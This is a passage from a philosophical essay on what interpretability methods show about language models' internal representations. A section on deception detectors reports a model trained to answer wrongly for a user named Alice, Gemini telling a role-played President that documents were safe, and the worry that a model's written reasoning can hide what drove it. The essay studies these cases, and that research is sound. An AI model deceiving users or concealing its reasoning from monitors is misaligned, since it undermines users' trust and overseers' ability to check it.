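This is strong evidence that a log of answers can omit information that the activations contain. The external scores include more than a log does, but they cover only part of what the model is disposed to do. A different question or further training might get the model to give the answer. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the probe was trained on about 2,000 questions with labelled answers and the external scores involved no such training.

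It is less clear that the models represent these facts. If a model never produces the right answer, perhaps nothing in it uses the information that the probe finds, and Harding's second condition fails for the task of answering. The model would then be like Dennett's sheikh, who owned an encyclopaedia that he could not read. Gekhman and colleagues could use the information themselves. When they used the probe to choose among sampled answers, accuracy rose by 12% relative to the model's usual method. To show that the model itself uses the information, researchers would have to change the activations that the probe reads and find an effect on something else the model does.

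### Accurate predictions without Newton's laws

A model's outputs can also suggest that it has learned more than it has. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. The simulation used Newton's laws, under which the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is F = Gm₁m₂/r². The accurate predictions might suggest that the network had learned something equivalent to these laws.

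To test whether the network already organised its predictions around forces, the researchers trained it further on a small number of examples in which the correct output was the force on a planet. If it did, those examples should have been enough, but the network predicted the wrong forces. When the researchers searched for formulas that fitted these predictions, they got laws that looked nothing like Newton's and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

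They generalised this into a test that needs no access to activations. Choose a theory that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). Train the network many times on small, random tasks in which the right output depends only on the state, and call the function it learns m. The test then measures two probabilities:

- P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) = φ(x′), which is high if the network treats inputs in the same state alike.
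- P(m(x) ≠ m(x′)) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′), which is high if it tells different states apart.

A network that always gives the same output scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both are needed.

A behaviourist can accept this kind of evidence, which also distinguished the two adding networks after one training step. The orbit example shows that accurate outputs on one task don't establish what a system represents, but it leaves open whether the system's behaviour as a whole could.

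The result also leaves open the possibility that the network represents the planets' positions or the shapes of their orbits. Kepler predicted the positions from those shapes without the concept of gravitational force, and he certainly had thoughts about planets. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that forces did not emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on up to 20 billion tokens, and looks for the reason in inductive biases, the assumptions that make a model generalise in one way instead of another.

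Vafa and colleagues also applied the test to Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and a network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike. The networks they tested tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next. Both this result and the interventions could be right, though they seem to conflict. A network might compute the board in its middle layers and the legal moves in its last ones, and new training might draw mostly on the last layers. If so, "The network has a model of the board" is true of one stage of its calculation but misleading about how it generalises.

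### Descriptions in ordinary language

Researchers train each probe to answer a single question. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt therefore trained a language model to answer any question about another model's activations, and Karvonen and colleagues developed the idea in *Activation Oracles* (2025). During training, the answering model receives activations together with questions and correct answers. If the activations come from a model told to talk like a pirate, for example, the correct answer to a question about its style mentions pirates.

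These descriptions are easier to read than a list of numbers, but a fluent description can be a guess. If the activations reveal what text the model was processing, the describing model may infer from that text what a reader would probably think. Garg's comparison with a classifier that sees only the input would be useful here too.

Researchers can also ask a model about its own states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic took the activations associated with a word, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and named the right concept in about a fifth of trials. Lindsey could check these reports because he knew which concept he had injected. The experiment suggests that a self-report can depend on the state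 it describes. But the model missed most of the injections, so its failure to report a state is poor evidence that the state is absent.

### When several explanations pass the same tests

Interventions narrow down what a network could be doing, but sometimes leave more than one possibility. Suppose a network has two inputs and should answer yes if exactly one of them is on. One method is to check whether at least one input is on and whether both are on, then answer yes if the first check passes and the second fails. Another is to check whether only the first input is on and whether only the second is on, then answer yes if either check passes. The two methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

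To test whether a network follows a given method, researchers match parts of its activations with the steps of the method. They run the network on two inputs, copy the activations matched to a step from one run into the other, and check whether the output is what the method would give if they copied that step's result in the same way. Méloux and colleagues, in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), applied such tests to networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They found that several different methods could pass the tests for the same network, and that one method could match different parts of it.

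Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). Under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the matching can be. They achieved perfect matches even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task. Roughly, this is possible because the matching can work like a lookup table. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, the matching can give each pattern whatever value the algorithm needs, and so it performs the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

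Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in their networks, so no undiscovered fact about the wiring could settle which of the rival explanations was correct. In that respect, the case is closer to Quine's indeterminacy of translation and Kripke's puzzle about which function a machine computes than to underdetermination. It differs from them because the tests ignored how the networks came to have their weights and were only one way of using the facts about wiring. Some rival explanations may also be true together, because a network can contain the steps of more than one method.

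Additional constraints can exclude many of the rivals. The most common is to allow only linear matching, or only small probes, as Harding suggests. Besides being convenient, a linear probe finds something closer to what the rest of the network can readily use, because the parts of a transformer begin by applying linear operations to the activations. In the Othello network, the linear constraint favours "mine" and "yours" over "black" and "white". Some of the network's components also support this reading, because they attend only to the moves of one player, alternating with each turn.

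An explanation should also predict how the network responds to unusual inputs, to noise in its weights and to further training. The networks that Braun and colleagues altered gave the same outputs but differed in how well they withstood noise. A network's training history can also help identify content by showing which information reduced its errors. The network's surroundings matter too if its states are supposed to be about particular things.

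Each of these constraints concerns how the network works or why it works that way, unlike a constraint that philosophers add to a theory only to break a tie. The constraints may still leave more than one explanation. When they do, it seems reasonable to say that the network's content is indeterminate to that extent, as Papineau and Dennett say about the frog.

### Where the labels come from

A probe for truth is a formula that multiplies a model's activations by certain weights, adds the results and checks whether the total is above zero. The formula contains no semantic words, so one might think it gives a nonsemantic account of what it is for a model to represent a sentence as true.

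Researchers find a probe's weights by training it on sentences that people have already labelled true or false. To label "Paris is the capital of France" as true, a person has to know what the sentence means and whether Paris is the capital. The probe therefore relies on semantic facts rather than defining them. This alone is no objection to using it, since chemists also began with samples that people already called water. But chemists went on to explain why H2O behaves as water does. A formula with thousands of weights that works for one model is more like Field's list of valences, because it doesn't explain why a particular pattern of activations represents truth.

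A short program can compute the Othello labels from the moves, marking whether each square is empty or belongs to the player whose turn it is, but no comparable program sorts English sentences into true and false by their letters. Neither the Othello program nor the rules of the game refer to meaning or belief. The test of whether the model uses the board information also avoids semantic words, since it counts how many predicted squares are legal. The Othello experiment is therefore the better example for someone who hopes to explain representation in nonsemantic terms, though the content found there is much simpler than a belief about Paris.

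The problem is worse for states such as an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) considers detectors meant to recognise when a model is trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To test a detector, researchers need examples that are clearly deceptive and others that are clearly honest. Labelling them requires claims about what the model believes and wants, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

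A label can be wrong in several ways. A stick insect misleads birds without trying to, and a dog may whine at the door because whining gets it into the garden, not because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user is called Alice may have only a reflex.

Another difficulty is role play. In one test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent guarding documents after a possible break-in, and a user who plays the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. If it was, it did not deceive the user, just as an author does not deceive readers when a character lies.

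A prompt may also change what the model believes, if it believes anything. After the secret-agent prompts and others like them, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. But when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They suggest that "I am Qwen" may therefore have been an honest mistake.

The obvious way to label deception without intentional terms is to check whether the output contradicts something the model said in another context. This mislabels some cases, and the natural repair is to add that the model *believed* the earlier statement and *wanted* the user to accept the later one. The repair brings back intentional terms, which is the problem Chisholm raised for behaviourism. Smith and colleagues consider labelling known falsehoods instead of deception, but "known" is also an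 intentional term. They also consider relying on the reasoning that models write out before they answer. This can settle some cases, but the written reasoning does not always reflect what led to the answer, and a future model might deceive without writing anything down.

Investigators can still test for deception by varying the scenario and checking whether the behaviour changes with what the audience believes. A dog that stops whining when its owner looks sceptical is a better candidate for deception than one that carries on. Investigators can use such tests to choose the first labels, train a probe on them, and then use the probe to reconsider doubtful cases. Evidence from activations adds to the behavioural evidence but does not replace it. Smith and colleagues think that for current models the labels may, in the worst case, be underdetermined.

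### A log of beliefs and desires

David Chalmers sets out the most explicit programme for this kind of research in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wants to interpret AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting to win a game. The main challenge he proposes is thought logging, or building a system that records all of a model's relevant attitudes over time. The log has to record whether the model judges that the Golden Gate Bridge is open, wants the user to visit it, or is only processing a sentence that mentions it, so finding a pattern of activations for the bridge would not be enough.

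Chalmers treats this as a version of the problem that Davidson and Lewis called radical interpretation, except that the interpreter can start from a complete description of the algorithm. The programme needs some theory of content to get from activations to propositions. Chalmers does not rely on a single theory, but draws on those that explain content by information, causes and use. He also treats attitudes as states with a certain role, so a system could have them, at least in an extended sense, without being conscious. Someone who thinks all content comes from consciousness would say that the log records something other than beliefs.

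The choice of theory would affect what goes into the log. At the same point in an Othello game, one theory might support the entry "This square is mine" and another "A move here is legal". If content is only a gloss, as Egan holds, both entries could be acceptable for different purposes. For ChatGPT's exchange with Guinzburg, the log would have to record whether the model judged that it had read her essays and whether it wanted her to think so, and a probe for truth could help only with the judgment.
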